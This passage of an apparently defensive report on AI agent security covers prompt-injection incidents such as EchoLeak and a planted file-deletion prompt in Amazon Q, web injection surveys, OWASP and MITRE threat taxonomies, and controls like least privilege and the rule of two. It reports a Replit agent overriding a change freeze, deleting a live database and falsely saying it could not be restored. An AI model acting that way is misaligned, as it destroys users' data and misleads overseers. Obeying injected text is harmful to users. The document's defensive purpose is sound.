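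Segal is probably right about the novelty, but a familiar tool with the same connections would have been just as useful to the thieves. The AI tool mattered because it connected one engineer's computer to two others, and attackers who had spent months preparing might well have found another connection. Neither Muncaster nor the Reuters report describes any hostile text that steered the tool, so the attackers may have used it just as the engineer could. If so, they stole access to a tool that had too much access itself, and a defence against prompt injection would have made no difference. Binance's decision to rebuild the access controls fits that explanation.

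An agent can also destroy live data without any attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent, which could write to the application's live database. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it. Lemkin described the incident in public posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

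The agent had read no hostile text, so a filter would have had nothing to catch. Lemkin's instruction to change nothing did not protect the database either. Denying the agent access to live data would have prevented this error, and would also have stopped an attacker who wanted the same result.

### Hostile text in the wild

In July 2025 an outsider added a hostile prompt to Amazon's Q Developer extension, a coding assistant, and Amazon shipped it to users in an official release. The prompt told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The agent would have acted with the developer's own permissions, so it could have done serious damage. Amazon said that a syntax error had kept the code from running and that the incident had affected no customer resources. It revoked the credentials that had let the outsider in and released a clean version. The attack failed because of the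 attacker's mistake, and no one can rely on that as a defence.

Other attackers leave their text on web pages for agents to read. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported cases of this on live websites in *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026. According to VPN Central's summary, *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, Unit 42 found 22 techniques for building such text and what it believes is the first observed use of it to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. That system could only approve or reject advertisements, but approving a fraudulent one could still expose many people to a scam. Finding the text on a page does not prove that anybody lost money.

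The following month, Google published the results of a much broader search. Its researchers looked through snapshots of the public web from Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They had a language model sort the matches, then checked the results by hand. Most of the first matches were harmless, because research papers, blog posts and security articles quote prompt injections to explain them. According to SecurityWeek, the genuine injections included pranks, attempts to improve a site's search ranking, attempts to keep AI agents away, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks.

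A few of the malicious injections were instructions to send out data such as passwords and keys. But Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, and took this as a sign that criminals had not yet used researchers' 2025 methods on a large scale. The security company Forcepoint published examples from live pages in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* cites both reports as evidence that traps for agents are slowly becoming more common on the web. This describes the trend fairly, though Google's own conclusion was more reassuring than the headline.

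Google's search also left out social media, and no crawl of public pages can show what arrives in private mailboxes. Its results therefore have little bearing on the invented invoice agent, which reads email. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, another study of web pages, that instructions can be planted by site owners and contributors as well as by outside attackers. Counts of injections on the web therefore include some instructions from people managing their own sites, for example by telling AI systems to stay out.

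By the summer, criminals were showing more interest. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed forums were developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, including some that hide the malicious instructions in calendar invitations. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). The advertisements don't prove that the tools work, and criminal sellers sometimes defraud their buyers. But tools at that price would let people without much skill attempt attacks that so far have mostly come from researchers.

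### What a detection count can show

According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of longer malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of all the prompts the company observed. Check Point takes the increase as a sign of more indirect prompt injection, because text planted in documents or aimed at agents tends to be longer than what an attacker types into a chat window.

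Length is only a stand-in for the thing of interest, however. A user can paste a long attack directly, and a short sentence in an email can be an indirect one. The figure also depends on the detector's mistakes. If $\pi$ is the true share of attacks among all prompts, $s$ the share of attacks the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless prompts it flags by mistake, then the share it flags in total is

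$$d = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 0.9% of harmless prompts. It would flag about 1% of all prompts, and roughly ten out of eleven flags would be false alarms. Google's experience with quoted examples suggests that false alarms are a real problem, although Check Point's detector may be far more accurate than this.

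The fivefold increase between March and May is more informative than the level in either month, because a detector with a steady error rate would not produce such an increase by itself. The cause may have been a change in the attackers' behavior, a change in the traffic or an update to the detector. Traffic changes as companies connect more agents to documents and mailboxes, because detectors then process more long text of every kind, including harmless text that looks suspicious. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of prompts in each month, the mix of products they came from and a sample that people had checked.

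Check Point's count supports the conclusion that companies' AI systems now encounter suspicious text often enough for an operator to expect some. Even an accurate count of attempts would not measure losses, because a detector blocks many of the attacks it recognises and misses others. Nor can an operator apply the 1% to the invoice agent's 4,000 monthly emails to predict 40 hostile ones, because Check Point measured prompts across its own customers, and nobody knows how closely one electricity distributor's mailbox resembles them.

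### Demonstrations on live products

Researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, named EchoLeak, that they say allowed the first "zero-click" attack on an AI assistant. The victim of such an attack does not have to open or approve anything. Copilot answers questions using the emails, files and other company data that its user is allowed to see. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an attacker with no account at the company could make Copilot leak that data outside the company by sending one specially written email. The email had to get past several defences, including a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch this kind of prompt injection.

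Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and the company finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The June advisory listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 (CVE is a public catalogue of software flaws), with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft made the slightly stronger claim that attackers had not reached users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Outsiders cannot check this because only Microsoft has the records for the whole service.

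*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Each product had access to private data, read text from strangers and could send information out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A buyer could therefore have identified Copilot's main weakness from a list of its features, without knowing anything about the email used in the attack.

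An attacker could reach the hypothetical invoice agent the same way, through an unsolicited email. But Copilot had only read access in the EchoLeak case, so the attacker could gain information but not money.

In about ten days of July 2026, four teams published attacks on AI agents, including one that poisoned an agent's memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents all four as examples of a single flaw, but the attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, fits that description poorly. The assistant can read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, and it waits for the user's click before running one of nine built-in tasks. Manifold Security found that the assistant never checked whether the click was real, so another extension in the same browser could fake one and start the task. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default, and critical for users who had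 allowed the assistant to act without asking.

This attack requires no hostile text, and the model responds as it would to a genuine click. The attacker exploits the assistant's access to the mailbox, which makes this another confused deputy, but the flaw is in ordinary code and can be fixed there. An organisation that tested only the model's resistance to prompt injection would have missed it. But the attacker must first get an extension into the victim's browser, whereas EchoLeak required only an email address.

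### Why so few cases are public

The victim of an attack on an agent may not notice it. A Copilot user whose data had leaked through EchoLeak would have seen no warning and clicked no link. At Cline, the tampering showed up as odd failures in the nightly builds, and Khan, who did not work there, spotted them. Binance received an alert because billions of dollars were moving, but a single payment of €18,000 would hardly stand out among the €6 million that the hypothetical invoice agent handles each month.

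Because the log would look routine, the invented subsidiary would probably learn of the theft only when the transformer firm asked about its unpaid invoice, perhaps a month later. The accounts department might well record the loss as supplier fraud. No one would count the case as a prompt injection unless somebody went back to the original email and found the hidden text.

A company can check its logs for signs of an attack and still miss a stolen key. Cline's first audit found, among other things, that authorised accounts had published every version of its command-line tool, but a thief with a stolen key would also publish through an authorised account. Only the audit's other check, which compared each release with the source code, could have exposed an altered version, and it could not reveal that someone still held a working key.

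Vendors also leave some flaws unreported. A vendor can fix a flaw in a product that runs on its own servers without asking customers to install anything, so it may see no need to announce the flaw. Microsoft's policy since 2024 has been to issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything, which is why EchoLeak has one. Less serious flaws can still leave no public record. After the attack on Amazon's coding assistant, the columnist Corey Quinn complained that Amazon had at first withdrawn the affected version without an announcement.

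Employees may have their own reasons not to report an incident. Segal points out in The Jerusalem Post that to report a suspected fake interview, an engineer has to admit to job hunting on a company laptop. He doesn't claim that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. Companies may also never have to tell a regulator about losses below the legal reporting thresholds.

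Demonstrations and detection counts have the opposite bias. Researchers build reputations by publishing attacks, and Check Point, Proofpoint, Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint all sell protection against them. The ratio of demonstrations to confirmed losses therefore reflects these incentives more than how often attacks succeed.

None of the cases here is the theft that would worry the invented subsidiary most, in which an email makes an agent pay a criminal. Even if no such theft had ever become public, dozens of companies could still have lost money this way. Suppose that one theft in twenty becomes public, each independently of the others. After 58 thefts, the chance that none had become public would be $0.95^{58}$, or about 5%.

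## Deciding which threats are material

Security teams, regulators and investors all call risks "material", but they use the word for different decisions. For a security team keeping a risk register, which lists an organisation's risks and who is responsible for each, a threat is material if taking it seriously would change the system's design or require someone senior to accept the risk. In incident reporting, an event is material if it is serious enough to report to an authority, though the law may use another word, such as "significant" in NIS2. For investors, information is material if a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Losing €18,000 through the invented invoice agent would hardly interest the US parent's shareholders, but it could well justify redesigning the agent. An organisation has to decide first which threats are material for the register, because the system's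 design depends on that decision.

### Seven kinds of threat

Most of what can go wrong with an agent comes under one of these headings:

- Indirect prompt injection: an outsider plants instructions in content the agent reads.
- Tool misuse: the agent does harm with a tool it is allowed to use.
- Excess privilege: the operator gives the agent more access than its task needs, so any failure can do more damage.
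- Stolen or spoofed identity: an attacker uses the agent's credentials or poses as the agent, and other systems accept the requests.
- Poisoned memory: an attacker gets false or hostile text into the notes an agent keeps between tasks, where it affects later work.
- Malicious or altered tools: an attacker supplies or tampers with a tool so that its description, code or output misleads the agent or leaks data.
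- Failures that spread: one agent's wrong or hostile output becomes another agent's trusted input.

Some of these threats need more than the obvious check. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes attackers compromising harmless tools already in an agent's environment, so reviewing a tool before installation is not enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there, and advises security teams to verify who the agent is acting for.

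The headings also overlap. Excess privilege is a weakness that makes every attack worse, and poisoned memory is often a prompt injection that takes effect later. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* gives an example in which a stored document contains hostile text disguised with unusual characters. The text makes an agent reveal its prompt and then call a tool with too many permissions. Scoring each heading separately in a risk register could count that loss three times. It is better to record each whole path from attacker to loss and use the headings to check that no path is missing.

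### How OWASP and MITRE divide the field

OWASP, the software-security project, published a Top 10 for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarise the entries and name a case for six of them:

| Rank | OWASP's entry | Closest heading above | Case named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | Prompt injection | EchoLeak |
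| 2 | Tool misuse | Tool misuse | Amazon Q |
| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | Excess privilege; stolen identity | None |
| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Malicious or altered tools | GitHub's tool server |
| 5 | Unexpected code execution | Tool misuse, where the agent can run code | AutoGPT |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | Poisoned memory | Gemini |
| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Spoofed identity; failures that spread | None |
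| 8 | Cascading failures | Failures that spread | None |
| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | None: a polished explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | None |
| 10 | Rogue agents | Tool misuse through the agent's own behaviour | Replit |

The ranking is based on expert judgement. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies contributed, and a review board that included specialists from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute checked the work. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that these "are not theoretical risks", which is too strong for some cases. Microsoft found no sign that attackers had used EchoLeak, and Amazon said the hostile prompt in its coding assistant never ran.

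OWASP has since compared expert opinion with incident records for its other list, which covers language model applications in general. ReversingLabs reports that for the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection stayed first even though few recorded incidents involved it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Expert opinion matched the records much better on "excessive agency", or giving a model too much power to act, which now ranks third. In OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls this the clearest agreement on the list. Zenity sells protection for agents, but the finding also fits the Replit and Binance cases, in which excessive access caused the damage without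 any known hostile text.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public knowledge base of attacks on AI, groups attack techniques by 16 attacker aims, called tactics. One attack usually involves several tactics. In the invented example, the hostile email gives the attacker initial access, the false bank account left in the supplier's record provides persistence, and the payment is the impact. MITRE's description of impact mentions business processes that look fine but have been altered to benefit the attacker.

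MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. These grades help with planning, but they do not measure how dangerous a technique is. Acquiring public models and datasets counts as realized, although that alone harms nobody, while criminals could be using a feasible technique by next month. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the latest phase of work. A register should therefore record which version of ATLAS it is based on.

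ATLAS has no obvious place for an agent that mistakenly pays an invoice twice, since every tactic assumes an adversary. OWASP's list covers agents that malfunction without an attacker, so a team can use it to look for missing threats and use ATLAS to work out how an attack would unfold.

### Four questions to ask about each threat

A team cannot tell from a general ranking which threats matter for its agent. Unexpected code execution is fifth on OWASP's list, but the hypothetical invoice agent has no tool for running code. The team has to examine its system, starting with the inventory it made of tools, data and connections when it identified the applicable laws.

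For each input the agent reads, the team should write down the least trusted person who can contribute to it. Strangers can write to a supplier database that looks internal, for example, if the agent copies details into it from emails. The *Lifecycle* survey distinguishes several kinds of attacker, including users who type prompts, outsiders who control emails or web pages, suppliers who can tamper with a tool, and insiders with access to logs and settings.

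The team should assess what the agent can reach indirectly as well as through its own tools. Cline's sorting agent, for example, was connected to the company's publishing keys only through shared temporary storage. To find such routes, the team should follow each tool's output to the next system that uses it.

Whether a threat is material depends partly on whether the action can be undone. Someone can delete a draft or restore an altered record from a backup, provided they notice the problem. A payment is much harder to recover once the thief has moved the money on, and nobody can recall leaked data. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by the Spanish regulator AEPD, recommends designing certain actions to be reversible from the start. It also warns that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract on someone's behalf, which a company may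 find hard to reverse even though no money has moved.

Whether a threat is material depends partly on who it harms. A late payment of €5,000 is trivial to an electricity distributor but could leave a sole trader unable to pay the rent. The AEPD wants the analysis to cover the organisation's own interests, such as preventing fraud and maintaining continuity, and the rights of the people whose data it processes. It also expects a new round of risk management when an organisation adds an agent to existing processing.

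A threat is material if assessing it would lead the team to remove a tool, add a check or ask a director to accept the risk. A threat that outsiders can trigger, with serious and irreversible results, is always material. The team can usually just monitor threats whose effects are small and easy to reverse. The assessment holds only for the current set of tools, so the team must repeat it whenever someone adds one.

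### The worst-case rule

It is hard to predict what a manipulated model would do, because that depends on the wording of an attack nobody has seen yet. David C of the NCSC avoids this problem with a worst-case rule, which is to assume that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. The team can then consider what an attacker could do with each tool.

In symbols, the worst-case loss is

$$W = \max_{s \in S} \ell(s)$$

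where $S$ is the set of all sequences of tool calls that the software around the model would carry out, and $\ell(s)$ is the loss from sequence $s$. The model's resistance to hostile text does not appear in the formula. Retraining the model or rewriting the system prompt leaves $W$ unchanged, and only removing or restricting tools can reduce it. Since an agent acting in error has the same buttons, $W$ also limits the damage it can do through its tools without an attacker.

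The formula uses sequences because tools can be more dangerous together than separately. An agent that can only edit bank details cannot send money, and one that can only make payments must send them to the account on file. An agent with both tools can steal money by changing the account and then paying it. Reviewers who approved the tools one at a time might miss this risk.

An agent can also cause harm through the people who read its output, and a list of its tools leaves them out. An agent that can only write summaries could still tell a clerk that a false account is genuine, and the clerk could then pay it. This risk is the ninth entry on OWASP's list. The team should therefore treat anyone who routinely acts on the agent's advice as part of what the agent can reach.

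### The lethal trifecta and the rule of two

The worst-case rule takes some work to apply to each agent, and developers often want a faster test. The best-known one is to check for the lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out that made EchoLeak possible. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that loading an image or showing the user a link can be enough to send data out, and that vendors usually fixed flaws of this kind by closing the route for sending data out.

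Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" includes any lasting effect, such as editing a record or making a payment. A session ends when the agent starts again with an empty context, so earlier text can no longer influence it. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

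Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the user's private messages to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the attack. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change which properties it has partway through a session. It could first browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its ability to communicate when it gains that access.

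The AEPD adopted the rule in February 2026 as a minimum threshold that organisations must never cross. Its example is also an agent that answers email, but the AEPD specifies that automatic actions include changing the agent's long-term memory and copying sensitive information elsewhere within the organisation. It treats the rule as a starting point, because data protection law also requires accurate information, minimal use of data and limits on automated decisions about people.

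| | Willison's trifecta | Meta's rule of two | The AEPD's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Theft of private data | The most serious effects of prompt injection | A security minimum for processing personal data |
| Actions covered | Sending data out | Sending data out or changing state | Any automatic action with effects inside or outside the organisation |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | A person or another reliable check must supervise | A person must supervise |
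| Status | One developer's advice | A company's framework | Guidance from an authority that enforces the GDPR |

The invented invoice agent shows why Meta's change matters. The agent reads strangers' emails and has access to private records, but has no tool for sending messages. A few characters of data might leak through a payment reference, but the thief wants money, and the trifecta does not cover theft of money. Under Meta's rule, the agent has all three properties because changing a bank account and issuing a payment both change state, so it should not run without supervision. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition for this reason and called the rule the best practical advice then available.

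Suppose another company runs an agent that reads fault reports from the public and posts notices on the company's public website. It has no private data, so it has only properties A and C, and the rule allows it to work alone. A false report could still make it announce a power cut across a whole town or send customers to a fraudulent payment page. Treating the website as a sensitive system would give the agent property B as well, but if every system worth attacking is sensitive, hardly any agent could have A and C without B. In an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". Meta accepted the criticism, changed the diagram and described the rule as a minimum.

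The rule of two can also fail when an organisation trusts the wrong sender. If criminals take over a real supplier's mailbox, their email comes from an address on the trusted list. The rule is therefore useful for rejecting designs quickly, but passing it is weak evidence that a design is safe. The worst-case rule identifies both problems because it starts from what an attacker could do with the tools.

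### The invoice agent before any controls

Assume that the invented agent works alone, with no limits on its tools and no checks on payments. Nannini and colleagues' description of a typical accounting agent includes matching invoices to purchase orders and sending them for approval, but this agent does neither. The four questions give these results:

| Threat | Who could start it | Worst result | Can the subsidiary undo it? | Who is harmed |
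|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Anyone who can email the agent | False bank details and diverted payments | Records, yes; payments, often not | The subsidiary and unpaid suppliers |
| Tool misuse by error | Nobody; a reminder could be enough | An invoice paid twice | Usually, since an honest supplier will refund it | Mainly the subsidiary |
| Excess privilege | The subsidiary, by granting it | Every other failure can affect all suppliers | It can withdraw access, but not past losses | The subsidiary and its suppliers |
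| Stolen identity | An intruder or insider with the agent's credentials | The same theft without an email | Often not | The subsidiary and its suppliers |
| Poisoned memory | Anyone who can email it, if it keeps notes | Wrong payments in later months | Notes, yes; payments, often not | The subsidiary and its suppliers |
| Altered tool | A tool supplier, or someone who breaks into its systems | Wrong payments or leaked records | Leaks, never | The subsidiary, its suppliers and their staff |
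| Failures that spread | Nobody, as it works with no other agent | None at present | Not applicable | Nobody |

Only the last threat can stay off the list of material risks, and it would become material if the subsidiary connected the agent to another agent. Duplicate payment is the least severe of the other threats, but it could happen often enough to justify a simple check.

Under the worst-case rule, the theft could take up to €6 million within a month. A thief who controlled the agent's tools could replace the bank details of all 1,200 suppliers and wait for the normal payments to go out. The subsidiary would normally still owe the suppliers, so it would have to pay twice, and the suppliers would be paid late. The thief could also read or corrupt all 1,200 supplier records.

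The maximum loss is €6 million if the thief can only redirect payments the subsidiary was going to make anyway. If the payment tool also accepts payments without an invoice, the thief could take the whole bank balance plus any overdraft, so the subsidiary needs to check whether the tool allows this. With 22 working days in a month, the agent pays out about €270,000 a day, so discovering a complete diversion after one day would save most of the money. Suppliers who expect to wait 30 days for payment would not raise the alarm that soon.

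### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Almost any agent with a payment tool looks disastrous if it is judged only by the loss its permissions allow. A clerk with the same permissions could also steal €6 million. Companies still employ clerks, but they plan for a dishonest one, which is why many require two people to approve a large transfer. The agent arguably needs such limits more. A clerk might well become suspicious at the tenth change of bank details in one morning, whereas an agent that follows a hostile instruction once may follow it hundreds of times.

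The objection is right that a worst case is not a forecast. If a company with 30 agents looked only at $W$, it might spend its whole budget on the agent with the largest figure, even if no outsider could send that agent anything. The company can avoid this mistake by also asking who can put text in front of each agent.

Likelihood estimates for agents are mostly guesses. Suppose the subsidiary's specialists think a serious diversion could happen between once in 50 years and once in two years, and cost between €270,000 and €6 million. The expected annual loss is then between €5,400 and €3 million, a range of more than five hundredfold. Recording the likelihood as "3 out of 5" would hide that uncertainty.

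The subsidiary can still decide despite the uncertainty, because it only needs to judge whether the chance of a loss is above the break-even point, as with the telephone calls to suppliers. A control that costs €10,000 a year and would prevent a loss of €270,000 breaks even if the yearly chance of that loss is about 4%. The specialists may be unable to say whether the chance is 10% or 40%, but they may well agree that it is more than 4%. If they cannot agree on that, testing might help to answer the question.

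The small number of recorded incidents is a poor reason to choose a low figure. David C recalls that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases and few owners had dealt with the risk. Attackers also adapt, and in the tests that Willison discusses in *New prompt injection papers*, attacks defeated most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time. Criminals have a good reason to keep attacking an agent that controls €6 million a month.

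### How much remaining risk is acceptable

No law gives a figure for the risk an organisation may accept. Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest to addressing the question, by requiring providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, but its owner also has to decide how much risk is acceptable without a set figure.

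Legal scholars have compared Article 9 with a principle from British safety law, under which risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the usual account, some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, and others are so small that they need little attention. An organisation may run a risk between those extremes only if reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. This is stricter than Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, which weighs cost and benefit equally. Hand's formula does not require a check that costs €30,000 a year and prevents an expected loss of €25,000, but ALARP probably does, because the cost is not grossly more than the loss prevented.

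The Act may require more than ALARP, because Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost. ALARP works best for hazards with a long record of accidents, which agents do not yet have. Without such a record, the organisation has to explain its judgement and say who made it.

It also matters who would bear the loss. The subsidiary's directors can risk the company's own money, within their duties to its owners, but they have much less right to accept risks for a sole trader who has never heard of the agent and gains nothing from it.

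### When not to use an agent

The case against deploying an agent is strongest when strangers can write to it, its actions are irreversible, and one successful attack would cause a loss that the organisation or its suppliers could not absorb. A reliable check outside the model can change that conclusion, but the agent saves no time if the check takes as long as the work itself. Meta acknowledges that its rule is a poor fit for some of the most wanted uses, including background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

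Ordinary software is often good enough. If every supplier submitted invoices through a form with fixed fields, a conventional program could compare the account number with the one on file and would never treat text in an invoice as a command. It would handle unusual invoices less well than an AI agent, so someone would have to deal with those.

The decision can also concern a single action. The clerk should keep making the changes to bank details. There are 20 a month at ten minutes each, so letting the invented agent make them would save little more than three hours' work a month, but it would give a stranger a way to reach all 1,200 records.

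## Limiting what a manipulated agent can do

The worst attack on the invented invoice agent fails if only a clerk can change bank details, even when a hostile email completely deceives the language model. David C advises designers to concentrate on protections like this, which apply a fixed rule to what the system can do, rather than just trying to keep hostile text away from the model. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of security in multi-agent systems, explains that if the model controls access, a hijacked model will grant it.

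In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested letting the model itself decide which operations to permit. Three models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, received a system prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then judged each of 150 proposed operations five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous ones, such as deleting protected files. That figure is on the high side because Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would confirm its own request. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

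Controls can be roughly ranked by what has to go right for them to work. The strongest is withholding a tool, because an agent cannot misuse a tool it lacks. Next are permissions, credentials, separation and written policies, which work if someone has set them up correctly. Human approval is weaker because it also requires a person to notice what is wrong, and training is weakest because it relies on the model to resist manipulation. However, a strong control implemented carelessly can be worse than a weak one implemented carefully.

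### Removing tools and narrowing permissions

According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to all its tools all the time, even those its task doesn't need. An ordinary program does one job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's needs change with each request and sometimes halfway through one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that a fixed set of permissions broad enough for all of an agent's tasks will often be too broad for any particular one. Agents don't reliably limit themselves either. The same paper cites tests across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

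The software that carries out an agent's tool calls has to enforce the removal of a tool, because deleting the tool's description from the prompt achieves little if the software would still run a call to it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a strict version of this enforcement, in which an operating-system kernel lets an agent call a function only if the agent holds a channel for it. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that gives agents tasks such as paying a bill in a simulated world and hides an attacker's instructions in the data their tools return. Moving an agent into its own compartment with every channel open barely changed its behaviour and made it no more secure, so isolation helps only if the channels the agent doesn't need are also closed.

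For the tools that remain, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines least privilege at five levels. For the invented invoice agent they could mean:

- Tools: the agent has no tool for editing bank details.
- Steps: it can draft a payment only after the software has matched an invoice to an order.
- Arguments: a payment can go only to the account on file and cannot exceed the amount ordered.
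- Data: a supplier lookup returns the name and open orders, but no bank account number.
- Delegation: a helper agent that reads attachments gets no access to payments.

Organisations easily overlook the need to limit the arguments an agent can pass to a tool. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Both tools are reasonable, but nobody has limited whose data they can reach.

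Some researchers set an agent's permissions separately for each task. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), a component outside the agent predicts the permissions from the task description before work starts, so an agent hijacked later cannot influence them. *Authorization Architectures* warns that descriptions can be ambiguous and that a manipulated request may call for more permissions than anyone intended. An agent that does the same job every day doesn't need its permissions predicted for each task, because a person can write them once.

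### Credentials that work for one action

Even a narrow permission usually depends on an API key, and a model that has seen a key can leak it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) proposes keeping keys in a vault. The agent names the service it needs, and trusted software adds the key as the request goes out. Because the model never has the key, a hostile email cannot make the model reveal it.

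*Delegation Without Trust* requires credentials to be short-lived, as NIST also recommends, and to work only for the software that received them. Their scope must narrow when one agent delegates to another. A hijacked agent can still misuse its own valid credential, so the credential must also specify the action it authorizes, for example one payment of €18,000 to one supplier for one invoice.

In Jing's system, a planner proposes an action, a gate judges it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and works only once. Jing added both conditions after earlier versions failed. The first version checked the description of an action but not the file behind it, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then replace it. In a live test, two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file. After the correction, none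 of the seven ran. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse old approvals, and making each approval single-use raised this to 100%.

The complete system cut the success rate of disguised dangerous commands from 98.3% to 7.7%, and wrongly refused 11.1% of normal tasks. Without the operating system's sandbox, the success rate was 30.8%, so much of the protection came from ordinary restrictions on file and folder access. Jing worked alone and designed both the system and the benchmark, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact percentages. Any approval system could be vulnerable to swapped files and reused approvals, and a buyer can test for both.

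### Separating the component that reads from the one that acts

David C cites the rule that an agent reading someone's text should hold only that person's privileges. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes software that can enforce a version of this rule. A monitor disables certain tools when the agent reads untrusted content and restores them when the agent receives trusted input or starts a fresh session. This can inconvenience honest senders. For example, if the monitor blocks image loading after the first untrusted email to stop data leaking through image requests, the pictures in honest emails won't load either.

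Under the rule, the model that reads a supplier's email in the hypothetical invoice agent must not be able to issue payments. A separate component has to issue them, and the designer must decide what data the model may pass to it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to limit what a manipulated agent can do. All six share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

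| Pattern | How it works | What outside text cannot do | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the model through the results | As the user, choose any action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Add a tool call | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
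| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a value in a strict format | Affect how the system handles other documents | Have the attacker's own document misjudged |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another, with no tools, reads outside text and returns values that the planner handles without seeing them | Reach the model that chooses the actions | Falsify the values |
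| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which ordinary software runs | Rewrite the program | Falsify the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Steer the answer directly from the prompt | Influence the search or summary made from the prompt |

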